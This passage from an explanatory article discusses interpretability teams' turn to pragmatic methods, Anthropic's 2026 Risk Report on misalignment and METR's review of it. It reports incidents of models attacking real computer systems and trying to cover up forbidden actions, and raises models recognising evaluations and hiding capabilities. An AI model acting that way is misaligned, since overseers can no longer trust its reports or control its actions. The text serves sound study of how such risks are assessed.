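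The largest teams have meanwhile changed direction. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Google DeepMind's team announced a move from ambitious reverse engineering to problems with measurable results, starting with simple methods such as prompting and probes. Anthropic's team long aimed to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable parts, but Lindsey reports that it now concentrates on work that could help safety immediately or within about 18 months. One reason is a growing need to investigate incidents in which models have attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. The shift reflects urgency as well as difficulty, so it does not show that full understanding is impossible.

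*The pragmatic interpretability trap* warns that the pragmatic approach may stop producing understanding. If interpretability has to beat black-box methods on every task, only work that improves the score will survive. The essay cites natural language autoencoders, which can describe thoughts that the model did not have and do not reveal which part of an activation produced the description. A comment on *A pragmatic vision for interpretability* adds that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted the uses of their theories. This is a fair argument for funding basic research, but a company deciding whether to release a model next month has to rely on the evidence it has.

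### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, shows how a developer combines incomplete evidence. One of its central claims is that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely". This comes close to a claim of absence, although it allows for some remaining probability. It has four supporting arguments:

- Experience with earlier Anthropic models makes such misalignment unlikely.
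- Experience with training processes designed adversarially makes it somewhat unlikely.
- The processes used to train these particular models are somewhat unlikely to have produced it.
- The models' alignment assessment makes it unlikely.

The arguments are stronger together than any one of them alone, but only if they do not fail for the same reason. If earlier models were also misaligned and recognised their tests, both their good record and the new models' good results could be misleading. Anthropic acknowledges that models may be aware of evaluations more often than it believes and may have stronger hidden capabilities.

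METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a review of this part of the report in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk of catastrophe was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

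Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they based it only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review. It made no redactions, and the reviewers say its feedback did not change their conclusions. Some examples in the internal version were missing from the public one, and they made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker than the public evidence had suggested. Outside readers therefore could not fully check that part of the argument.

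It is consistent to accept a low estimate of risk while rejecting much of the evidence for alignment. A simple calculation shows why:

risk = P(misaligned) × P(catastrophe if misaligned)

Suppose the evidence leaves the first probability between 1% and 20%, and the models' limited capabilities keep the second at 0.1%. The risk is then between 0.001% and 0.02%. If more capable models raise the second probability to 10%, the same evidence about alignment gives a risk between 0.1% and 2%.
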